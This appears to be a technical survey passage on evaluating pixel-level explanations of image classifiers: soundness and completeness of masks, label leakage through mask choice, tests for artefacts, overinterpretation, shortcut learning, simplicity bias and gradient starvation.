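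Completeness drops below 1 when the map recovers less than the original probability, and soundness drops below 1 when it produces more. The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ limit the influence of labels with negligible probabilities. A method's overall score is the average of its results on each image's worst label.

For one photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. The table compares three methods on these two labels, with both constants set to zero. The first two are versions of Gupta and colleagues' search with different smoothness penalties, and the third is an earlier method by Phang and colleagues.

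| Method | Insertion area, "desk" | Insertion area, "desktop computer" | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothness penalty | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Weak smoothness penalty | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

The weak penalty gives the best completeness, but its mask for "desktop computer" more than doubles the probability the network assigned to that label. The strong penalty lowers completeness by 0.03 and doubles soundness.

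The perfect soundness in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because that method returns the same mask for every label and never searches for one that supports "desktop computer". Gupta and colleagues call this cheating, and their own method's soundness also rose sharply when they made it return one mask for all labels. A soundness score therefore means little unless the method has searched for masks that support the wrong labels.

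The score also depends heavily on ε₂. The soundness of the "cat" mask on the ship is about 0.006 (0.001/0.18) when ε₂ is 0.001, and 0.56 when ε₂ is 0.1. Gupta and colleagues use both values in different experiments, so their scores are comparable only within an experiment.

### What makes a search sounder

Two common tricks make masks look tidier. A smoothness penalty (total variation) charges the search for every difference between neighbouring mask values. Upsampling makes the search work on a coarse mask, here 56 by 56, and enlarges it to 224 by 224. Researchers used to justify both by how natural the masks looked. Gupta and colleagues measured their effect on a ResNet-18, using ImageNet photographs and each photograph's two most probable labels:

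| Search | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trick | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 |

They describe the loss in completeness as slight. That fits some of their experiments, but here completeness falls by about a quarter. The gain in soundness is still much larger than this loss.

The toy classifier shows why smoothness helps. A mask that leaves one unbroken block visible has at most two borders, so "fence" can't score more than 0.3. Gupta and colleagues also prove a result for linear classifiers. Suppose 60 pixels each add 1 to the score and 40 each subtract 1, for a total of 20 in favour of the label. A search that can choose any pixels can pick the 40 negative ones and make the image appear to support the opposite label. If the pixels are in random order and the search must keep one long unbroken run,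 the run will probably have roughly the same balance as the whole image, so it supports the correct label. Real photographs aren't in random order, and evidence against a label may all lie in one place, so the theorem explains why smoothness helps but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Smoothness doesn't solve the problem when there are many wrong labels to try. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Gupta and colleagues took the worst of all ten labels and set ε₂ to 0.1. Soundness then can't fall below 0.1, because g is at most 1. Without a smoothness penalty, soundness averaged 0.10, so for nearly every image the search could raise some wrong label to almost full probability. The strongest penalty raised soundness only to 0.19.

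Their other change was to fill the masked area with randomly chosen training images, redrawn at every step of the search. A fixed pattern of grey then can't help, and the visible pixels have to outweigh whatever the other image shows. On Imagenette, this gave 0.84 for both completeness and soundness. A search with grey fill gave 0.64 for completeness and 0.76 for soundness, even though the scoring used grey.

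A map of random numbers scored 0.69 for soundness on the same images, higher than the 0.58 for optimised masks without upsampling. A method that finds no evidence for any label can't support a wrong one, so soundness is informative only when read together with completeness, which was 0.38 for the random map.

This matters for explanation size because the smallest sets come from searches that can pick individual pixels. SIS and ReX can both return scattered pixels, and neither has a smoothness penalty to limit the patterns those pixels can form.

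### When the choice of pixels gives the label away

The masks in those experiments exploit a fixed classifier. The risk is greater when a second network trains on the masked images, because it can learn to predict the label from the mask alone. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) call this encoding in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They studied methods that jointly train a selector network, which receives the whole image and chooses pixels, and a predictor network, which classifies the image from those pixels.

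One such method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits with a single pixel per image. One pixel can't show a digit, so the selector had in effect classified the image and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues prove that one pixel is always enough for such a code if the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes.

Their test, EVAL-X, trains a separate classifier on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. The positions of the visible pixels are then unrelated to the label, so the classifier can't learn to infer the label from them. EVAL-X reached 11.4% accuracy on the single pixels L2X selected, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. It reached 86.7% on pixels selected by their own method, REAL-X, whose predictor also trains on random masks. On chest X-rays showing either a normal or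 an enlarged heart, accuracy with L2X's selections fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time.

Ordinary attribution maps leak labels too. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, turned attribution maps of CIFAR-10 pictures into black-and-white masks and trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. They separate the sources of information with an identity:

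I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

Here C is the class, M the mask, x′ the masked image and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The left side is what a retrained network can learn from the masked images. The first term on the right is the contribution of the pixel values, which an evaluation should measure. The second is the class information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that the masked image doesn't reveal. If every masked pixel has the same colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask counts toward the left side. This affects ROAR and complicates any experiment that retrains a classifier on the few pixels a search has kept.

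Rong and colleagues make the mask hard to detect by replacing each masked pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The weights are 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. When masked pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of eight attribution methods obtained by removing the most important pixels first was almost uncorrelated with the ranking obtained by removing the least important first (rank correlation −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also became unnecessary, since rankings with and without it now correlated at 0.84 and 0.94. The resulting test, ROAD, takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time and is still in use, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). However, *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*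 (2024) found that ROAD's rankings still varied between datasets and networks.

#### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. An explanation encodes if

P(label | visible values, and the method chose these pixels) ≠ P(label | visible values).

In one of their examples, a label depends on three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An explanation method shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. Someone who sees that a is 1, but doesn't know how the method chooses which coin to show, can conclude only that the label is 1 with probability 0.7, because c could be 0 or 1. Someone who knows the method's rule can infer that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9. The extra 0.2 comes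 from c, which the explanation never shows.

ROAR gives this explanation its best possible score, because removing the chosen coin leaves nothing that predicts the label. EVAL-X does better only when explanations can be as long as necessary. If they can show only one coin, it still scores the encoding explanation above one that always shows c. Puli and colleagues developed another test, STRIPE-X, and proved that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. EVAL-X can also miss encoding in practice. For film reviews, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built ten-word explanations from the predicted labels and word statistics, without querying the model again, and EVAL-X's classifier still reached 83.7% accuracy on them.

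Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand's *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) proves that leakage is impossible exactly when the probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values inside that set. Their method therefore reveals features step by step and bases each choice only on what it has already revealed.

By this standard, SIS, ReX and mask optimisation can all leak, because they use the whole image to decide which pixels to keep. This is less serious if the classifier is fixed, because it has not trained on the search's masks and so has had no chance to learn a code from them. However, it may already respond to some mask shapes as if they were evidence, as in the frog example.

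### The reply from minimal sets

Kelly and colleagues, who use ReX to compare classifiers, have a reasonable reply to much of this. They confirm every set with the classifier itself, so nobody has to judge whether a heatmap looks right. The visible pixels keep their original values. The sets are also "almost always inside, or overlapping, a human-provided segmentation", according to two earlier studies with ReX, one by Chockler and colleagues. If mask shapes alone produced the labels, there would be no obvious reason for the sets to fall on the object.

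The first point establishes whether the set is sufficient for the chosen replacement value, but not why. Kelly and colleagues guarantee only that sufficiency. The classifier also confirmed the "frog" mask, where the visible pixels were unmodified too.

The position of the sets is better evidence, but "inside or overlapping" is a loose criterion. If an object fills 30% of a photograph, ten pixels scattered at random have a 97% chance of including at least one on the object. Photographers also tend to put objects in the middle. Gupta and colleagues found that a plain blob at the centre of the image, chosen without using the picture or the network, had an insertion area of 0.74 on Imagenette, the same as their optimised masks. The argument would be stronger if the share of each set that lies on the object were compared with the share for centred sets of the same size and shape.

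Kelly and colleagues searched only for the label that each classifier had given, so their results can't show whether ReX would find equally small sets for wrong labels. ReX may be less prone to this than gradient-based searches, because it builds its ranking from whole regions before it selects single pixels, but that needs testing. They also acknowledge that almost all of ReX's masked images are unlike the training data. They take the classifiers' sensible answers as a sign that the networks handle such images well, but it is disputed whether sensible answers show that.

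### Six tests

The dispute is easier to resolve for a particular classifier and search than in general. The first of the tests below addresses the objection most directly.

#### Search for a wrong label

One test is to run the same search with the same settings for a label that the classifier considers very improbable. The search fails if it finds sets of pixels for wrong labels that are about as small as those for the right one and reach a similar confidence. For example, if "peacock" needs 4% of the pixels and "teapot" needs 5%, the 4% is weak evidence about how the classifier recognises peacocks. If no set below 60% gives "teapot", there is much less reason to think that the small "peacock" set is an artefact for that image.

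The wrong labels should name things that are absent from the picture. Gupta and colleagues show photographs of elephants and zebras together. The network assigned nearly all its confidence to one animal, but their search found a sensible mask for each. A small set for "zebra" is a correct finding in such a picture. Trying several wrong labels also helps, because the CIFAR-10 results were much worse over all ten labels than over the top two.

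#### Compare with random sets of the same size

One test is to draw many random sets of pixels, each the same size as the explanation, and record how often they preserve the predicted label. If the explanation forms a patch, scattered pixels are too weak a comparison, so some of the random sets should have the same shape in a different place, and some should sit at the centre of the image. The explanation fails the test if these sets preserve the label nearly as often as it does. This may mean that the fill used for the hidden pixels favours the label, or that the evidence is spread across the whole image, as in a photograph of a forest. In either case, the location of the original set carries little information.

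If one random set in 1,000 gives the label by luck, a search that tests 10,000 sets would find about ten such sets on average. A fair comparison should therefore allow random selection as many attempts as the search and compare the best results from each.

#### Change the replacement

One way to test the set is to use a second replacement, such as ROAD's neighbour averages or a series of other photographs. The explanation fails if the classifier no longer predicts the label under a replacement at least as reasonable as the first. Missingness bias is one cause of this failure.

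Passing this test can't substitute for the wrong-label search, because a mask for a wrong label can evidently still work when the replacement changes. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, Gupta and colleagues scored the same masks using grey and then random images as the replacement. Without a smoothness penalty, soundness was 0.28 with grey and 0.35 with random images.

Another test is to apply the same mask to many unrelated photographs. If the classifier gives them the same label, the mask's shape must be responsible.

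#### Repeat the search from other starting points

ReX starts from random partitions of the image, and gradient searches start from an initial mask. Kelly and colleagues used one random seed throughout, which makes the comparison between classifiers fair but doesn't show how much a set would change on another run. The result fails if the size varies widely between runs, or if each run returns a set that shares almost no pixels with the previous ones.

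Some variation between runs is harmless. On the toy classifier, one run may return {A} and another {B}, because either is enough. If twenty runs keep returning the same two or three sets, this suggests that the image contains the evidence more than once, whereas twenty unrelated sets suggest that many arbitrary masks work.

#### Randomise the model's weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and then explaining the new network's output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should look different. If the explanation method returns much the same pixels, it fails the check, because it is responding to the picture's edges or layout and not to what the network learned. Gupta and colleagues randomised the last layer of a ResNet-18 and judged by eye that their maps became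 less coherent. If the explanations are sets of pixels, one can instead measure their overlap with the Dice score and compare their sizes.

This test detects a different fault from the first one. The "frog" mask exploits the trained weights, so it would probably stop working without them. A search can therefore pass this test and still produce masks that support wrong labels.

#### Look for further disjoint sets

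After finding the first set, the search should continue through the remaining pixels, as SIS does. Finding a second or third set shows that the classifier did not need the first. It is not a failure, since Shitole and colleagues found several sets in some photographs, and Gupta and colleagues found up to four nearly separate masks for one photograph, each of which supported the correct label.

A small explanation may be an artefact if the search keeps finding more sets of pixels that produce the label after it has used up the object and moved on to empty sky or the corners of the frame. These sets may reflect a real association between the background and the label, or they may come from the fill. Searching the same leftover pixels for a wrong label helps to distinguish the two. If the search finds sets for "teapot" in the sky of a peacock photo as easily as it finds sets for "peacock", the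 fill or the mask's shape is the more likely cause.

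## Why a classifier can decide from few pixels

A sufficient set of pixels can pass every test for artefacts and still look like noise. In 2021 Carter and colleagues used the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier is confident but people see nothing meaningful in the pixels that make it confident. Their experiments are the usual starting point for studying why so few pixels can be enough, although one of them supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to.

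### Confident labels from a few dozen pixels

Carter and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. For each test picture that a network labelled with at least 99% confidence, they used SIS to find a small set of pixels that kept the confidence at 99% when they replaced the rest with the dataset's mean colour. The sets averaged about 22 to 26 pixels, or 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, depending on the network.

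They then kept exactly 5% of every picture, which is 51 pixels. One version kept the 51 pixels that the search masked last, and a control version kept 51 random pixels. They tested the ordinary networks, trained on whole pictures, on both versions. They also trained new networks from scratch on each version and tested them on the same version of the test pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

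| Training and test | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on whole pictures | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Trained on whole pictures, tested on the selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Trained on whole pictures, tested on a random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Trained and tested on the selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Trained and tested on a random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

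The ordinary networks lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy when given only the 5% of pixels that the search selected. When given a random 5% instead, they did no better than guessing.

For ImageNet, the researchers used batched SIS with the Inception v3 network and a threshold of 90%. The sets averaged 9.1% of the photograph overall, but 40% for English foxhounds. Many sets lay outside the object. For a pizza, the pixels followed the plate and the table; for a giant panda, they included bamboo; and for a traffic light, they lay in the sky. New networks trained on a selected 10% of each photograph reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original network on whole photographs.

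The selected pixels were of little use to other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% pixel subsets of the CIFAR-10 test images with 94.8% accuracy. On those same subsets, accuracy was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained on the same data from a different random start, 29.2% for a ResNet20 and 27.5% for a VGG16.

Carter and colleagues also asked four people to label 100 test pictures with 5%, then 30%, then 50% of the pixels visible. Their average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2%, while people get about 94% of whole CIFAR-10 pictures right. The 19.2% isn't quite a fair comparison with the networks' 93% to 95%, because the four people hadn't chosen the pixels or practised on such pictures. Networks that hadn't done either scored 26% to 29%. The people also had a slightly easier task, because they saw only pictures that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. Most of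 the gap therefore seems to come from who chose the pixels, and less of it from a general difference between human and machine vision.

### Do the chosen pixels give the label away?

The search chose the 51 pixels using the whole picture and the original network's prediction, so the choice of pixels could itself carry the label, as L2X's did. The new networks' accuracy therefore doesn't prove that 51 pixels contain nearly everything needed to recognise the picture, although Carter and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion and call the subsets valid statistical patterns in the benchmark.

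One of their own controls bears on this. They trained each kind of network on subsets that a different kind had chosen:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its type's accuracy on whole pictures | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that the subsets contain signals any architecture can use. But the accuracy depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels, rather than on which was trained on them. A ResNet20 given 51 pixels selected by a ResNet18 is 94.88% accurate, compared with 92.52% for a ResNet20 given whole images. The most likely explanation is that the new network recovers the ResNet18's prediction from the pixels, including its mistakes. Removing distracting pixels might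 also help a weaker network, but that would not as easily explain why three architectures score within 0.1 points of one another.

The ImageNet results support the same explanation. A new Inception v3 gave the right label as its first guess for 71.4% of photographs when trained on selected pixels and 64.5% when trained on random ones. When any of its five best guesses could count, the network trained on random pixels did better, at 85.4% compared with 83.7%. Selected pixels should have improved both measures if they simply held more information about the photograph. The four further guesses added less with selected pixels than with random ones, which is what we would expect if the selected pixels mainly pass on another network's single best guess.

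Training a network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did with attribution maps, would show how much the pixels' positions reveal about the label. This test would miss the choice of colours, which can also reveal the label. For example, if a search keeps green pixels whenever the network predicts "frog", their colour reveals the prediction wherever they are.

None of this affects the first finding. When the researchers ran the original networks on 2% or 3% of the picture, the networks gave their labels with 99% confidence.

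### Pictures repeat themselves

The random control is better evidence about the pictures themselves, because random positions can't reveal a label. From 51 random pixels, the new networks classified half the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, five times the rate of guessing. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a random tenth of the pixels was enough for 64.5% accuracy. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a random tenth still gives a coarse version of the whole photograph. But a network has to learn to read it. The original Inception v3, which was not trained on such pictures, got only 0.75% of them right.

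Larger parts of an object repeat information too. In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) counted the non-overlapping sufficient sets a network has for one photograph. Their software divides the photograph into 16 regions, masks the one that matters least and repeats this with ever smaller regions until masking any of them would change the label. Like SIS, it then looks for another sufficient set in the rest of the photograph.

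In a photograph of a cat, six sets of pixels were each enough for a ResNet-101 to classify the image as "Egyptian cat" with the mean colour everywhere else. One set included the right eye and facial stripes, another an ear, and another the stripes on the body. Masking all six changed the label to a kind of butterfly. The software treats every photograph separately, but similar parts kept turning up: eyes and ears for cats, black dots on red for ladybirds, and one side of the face for great grey owls. This recurrence is hard to explain as an accident of the mask's shape.

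Redundancy may also explain why SIS sets often lie away from the object. Carter and colleagues were surprised that the search often masked the most salient pixels first. While most of a pizza is visible, masking one piece barely lowers the classifier's confidence, because the other pieces provide the same evidence. The search can therefore mask the pizza piece by piece, and once little evidence is left, the plate and the table may be enough for the classifier to keep the label.

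### Cues that happen to work

A network can recognize a pizza from the plate alone only if it has learned to connect plates with pizza. Ordinary training rewards any cue that separates the classes in the training pictures, whether or not it belongs to the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A network trained on pictures of cows on grass may miss a cow on a beach, and a captioning network may describe a green hillside without animals as a "herd of grazing sheep".

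A toy example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" shows how a shortcut can reduce the number of pixels a network needs. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the corners and ignored the shapes. It classified new pictures well if they followed the same pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A few white pixels in one of the star corners should be enough for such a rule to classify a picture as a star, whatever shape they form.

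A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a small metal token visible on the scan, and then used that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Shortcuts can also be large, as when a classifier recognizes a cow by the grass, which may fill most of the photograph. The size of an explanation therefore doesn't show on its own whether a classifier used a shortcut.

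People can see shortcuts such as grass and metal tokens, but the scattered pixels in the CIFAR-10 experiments are not recognisable parts of anything, so Carter and colleagues treat them as a separate problem. An ordinary accuracy test can miss both problems because the test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same cues. Collecting more pictures doesn't necessarily help, because even very large datasets contain systematic biases, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

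### Easy cues first

Experiments on simplicity bias suggest that a network often learns only the shortcut or the object, whichever is easier, though it could in principle learn both. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built pictures with two halves, a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart.

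In one experiment, each picture had two halves, a digit (0 or 1) and a photograph of a car or truck. Randomly exchanging the digits between test pictures reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while exchanging the photographs hardly changed it. The networks had learned to tell 0 from 1 and ignored the cars and trucks. In such a case, a handful of pixels in the middle of the digit would probably be enough to classify the picture.

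The preference for simple cues can reduce accuracy. In one artificial dataset, networks relied on the simple cue even though it could give at most 95% accuracy and each of the complex cues could give 100%. A cue counts as simpler if a boundary between the classes that uses only that cue needs fewer straight pieces. Natural photographs don't have such clearly separate cues. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. It is therefore less certain how extreme the bias is in ordinary photographs.

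#### How the training signal disappears

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, helps to explain why the second cue gets so little attention. With two classes, let m be the lead of the correct class's logit over the other. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and the size of its gradient with respect to m is

1 / (1 + exp(m)),

which equals 1 minus the confidence in the correct class:

| Lead m | Confidence | Size of the gradient |
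|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Once the network classifies a picture with 99% confidence, that picture changes the weights about 50 times less than it did at the start of training, regardless of which cue produced the confidence.

Suppose every picture contains two reliable cues, one with a value of 1 and a fainter one with a value of 0.1. The network multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to get m. Both weights start at zero. At each training step, a weight grows in proportion to its cue's value, so the first weight grows ten times as fast as the second. Because the first cue's value is also ten times as large, it contributes 100 times as much to m. When m reaches 4.6, the first cue contributes 4.55 and the second 0.05. The second cue alone would give a confidence of 51%, barely above chance. If the training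 pictures had lacked the first cue, the second could have brought m to 4.6 by itself, but in about 100 times as many steps.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, originally to describe how frequent cues slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a more general version: if a network's responses to two cues are linked, strengthening the stronger cue reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two classes, two cues and extremely wide networks, whose output is almost linear in their weights. Real networks can lose the weaker cue entirely. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes an extreme form in which the network effectively forgets every other feature once the simple ones classify the training set perfectly.

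### One view among several

Gradient starvation requires one cue to be stronger or easier to learn than another. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) considers cues that are equally easy to learn. A car has headlights, wheels and windows, and any of these "views" can identify it. Most photographs show all of them, but some angles hide one or more.

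In their simplest example, each class has two views. Both are visible in 80% of the pictures, only the first in 10% and only the second in the other 10%. Training then goes through two stages:

1. Depending on its random starting weights, the network quickly learns one of the two views. This is enough to classify 90% of the pictures, which then add almost nothing to the gradient.
2. The other 10% are too few to teach the network the second view, so it memorises them by their random noise.

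The network reaches 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 90% on new ones. Another network, with different starting weights, may learn the other view. Averaging the outputs of several networks combines the views and recovers most of the missing 10%. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for a two-layer network and artificial data.

Experiments on real networks fit the theory. On CIFAR-100, ten ResNet-34 networks had similar accuracies, averaging 71.7%. Averaging their outputs gave 76.9%, while training all ten together as one large network gave only 68.9%. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained new networks on an eighth of the internal signals of a trained ResNet. Accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.1% for a wide network and from 76.1% to 70.8% for a narrower one. This is evidence of a lot of repetition inside the network. It is weaker evidence of repetition between parts of a picture, because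 each internal signal may already combine information from a large area.

Under the theory, the CIFAR-10 subsets may have failed to transfer because the second network learned different views. But this doesn't explain the size of the failure very well. With two equally likely views per class, about half the subsets should work for a second network, but only 26% to 29% did, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Either each class has many more views, or the subsets partly depend on peculiarities of the network used to select them, or both.

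The simplest example also can't account for six sufficient sets in one photograph of a cat. Allen-Zhu and Li allow for more than two views, with each network learning some of them. Kawano and colleagues also found that, across a range of convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet, the average number of separate sufficient sets had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy. More accurate networks may have learned more views.

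### High confidence from partial evidence

Softmax confidence can stay high after a large loss of evidence. Suppose a ten-class network gives the winning class a logit of 14 and the other nine classes a logit of 0, for a confidence of 99.999%. If masking halves the winning logit to 7 and leaves the others at 0, the confidence is still 99.2%, so the remaining pixels pass a 99% threshold with half the evidence.

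In experiments by Carter and colleagues, confidence was slightly higher on the selected 5% of pixels than on the whole image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the increase was 0.035 for ResNet20, 0.016 for ResNet18 and 0.012 for VGG16. Saturation explains why confidence needn't fall, but not why it rose. It probably rose because the search also masks pixels that support other labels.

To find out how much overconfidence contributes, Carter and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number so that confidence better matches accuracy. They then looked for 99% sets again:

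| Network | Set size before | Set size after | Pictures at 99% before | Pictures at 99% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.4% | 2.9% | 7,829 | 5,805 |
| ResNet18 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 8,596 | 5,934 |
| VGG16 | 2.2% | 8.3% | 9,048 | 23 |

For the two ResNets, the sets grew but remained tiny. The VGG16 figure is nearly useless because only 23 pictures still reached the threshold. The ResNet comparison is also imperfect, since the pictures that stay above 99% are probably the easier ones. Saturation therefore seems to make the sets somewhat smaller but not to be the main reason for their size. It can't explain why the label stays the same, because dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is highest.

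### Needing few pixels and using many

A classifier can use most of an image even when a small part is enough to produce the same label. In the toy classifier, A alone is enough for the label, but A, B, C and D can all affect the score. Kelly and Chockler's averages show the same difference in real photographs, where 4% of the pixels kept the label, while a complete set at the original confidence required 53%.

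The many sets of pixels found near the edges of ImageNet photographs show that the background can be enough for the network to decide, but not that it ignores the object when the object is visible. Carter and colleagues overlook this distinction when they infer from these sets that the network relies heavily on backgrounds and fails to focus on the objects. For a photograph of a pizza, one could test the inference by masking the plate and table and checking whether the network still predicts the same label, or by removing the first set and searching the remaining pixels for another. Either test might show that the pizza is sufficient too.

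Sufficient and necessary features also carry different risks. If the plate is sufficient for the label "pizza", the network may give that label to an empty plate. It may fail to recognise a pizza in a cardboard box if the plate is necessary. A developer who finds only a sufficient set has evidence of the first risk but not the second.

### Shape, texture and human recognition

Researchers separately dispute which properties of the whole picture networks use. Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks depend strongly on texture and largely ignore an object's overall shape. The claim is based mainly on an earlier experiment with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Networks tended to classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, while people tended to call it a cat. If networks relied mainly on texture, small sufficient sets would be easy to explain,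 because a small patch of skin shows the texture as well as the whole animal does.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in that experiment. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage. It also came with colours and small contours. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have made them think of shape.

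Their alternative is to weaken one property at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut pictures into a grid of tiles and shuffled them, using 3 by 3 tiles to disrupt the overall shape and 6 by 6 to disrupt smaller shapes as well. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and they removed colour by converting pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 photographs into 16 everyday categories. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures:

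| Viewer | 3 by 3 tiles | 6 by 6 tiles | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained with captions) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

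The basic ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the researchers removed most of the texture from the images, but only 28% when they shuffled small tiles of each image. It evidently depended more on small shapes, such as the outline of an ear, than on texture. Better training more than doubled the 28% with the same architecture, so the weakness isn't inherent in convolutional networks. Burgert and colleagues caution that modern training already includes distortions that resemble shuffled tiles, which may explain some of the improvement. Shuffling also creates false edges at the tile borders.

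A shuffled picture contains every original tile, so any small part that was sufficient on its own may well survive inside one of them. Yet the basic network usually no longer gave the original label. When a small part is surrounded by plain grey, nothing else supports a different label, but in a shuffled picture the 35 other tiles and their borders can. A network with small sufficient sets is therefore not necessarily robust when the rest of the picture is misleading.

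CLIP comes closest to people on every measure except colour, where DeiT and ViT are about as close. Burgert and colleagues suggest that training on captions encourages more human-like vision. The evidence is thin, because DeiT reached 0.73 on the small tiles without being trained on captions. Only people did practically as well without colour.

People can also recognise things from small pieces. They kept three quarters of their accuracy when the 36 tiles, each about 37 pixels wide, were in the wrong order, and most of us can recognise a cat from one eye and an ear. But people can't name an object from 51 scattered pixels, which preserve neither small shapes nor texture in any ordinary sense. Overinterpretation is therefore remarkable more for the kind of evidence the network uses than for the amount. Geirhos and colleagues report that people also respond faster when an object appears in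 its expected surroundings, but that missing surroundings reduce people's performance much less than networks'.

The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on different kinds of images and found that networks for medical images relied more on colour, while those for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A small sufficient set of pixels may therefore be reasonable for a picture of farmland, since one patch of a field looks much like the next.

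### What reduces overinterpretation

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies and judged them by whether the sufficient input subsets grew, because people had found larger subsets easier to recognise. The first was an ensemble, which averages the logits of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for a single network, and its sufficient subsets were larger. The researchers think this is because different networks respond to different signals, so the ensemble becomes confident only when several of these signals are present.

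Larger pixel sets aren't necessarily more meaningful. If one network needs 25 meaningless pixels and a second needs 25 others, their average may need all 50, which would still be meaningless to a person. The human test used pixel subsets from single networks, covering 5%, 30% and 50% of the picture, so it doesn't establish that an ensemble's slightly larger sets are easier to recognise.

Shah and colleagues found that ensembles didn't remove simplicity bias in their datasets. The two results are compatible because the benefit of an ensemble depends on how easy each cue is to learn. When several cues are about equally easy, models with different starting weights learn different ones, and the ensemble combines them. But if one cue is much easier than the rest, every model learns it and averaging adds nothing. An ensemble should therefore help when the cues are a car's headlights and wheels,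 but not when the easiest cue is a digit printed above a truck.

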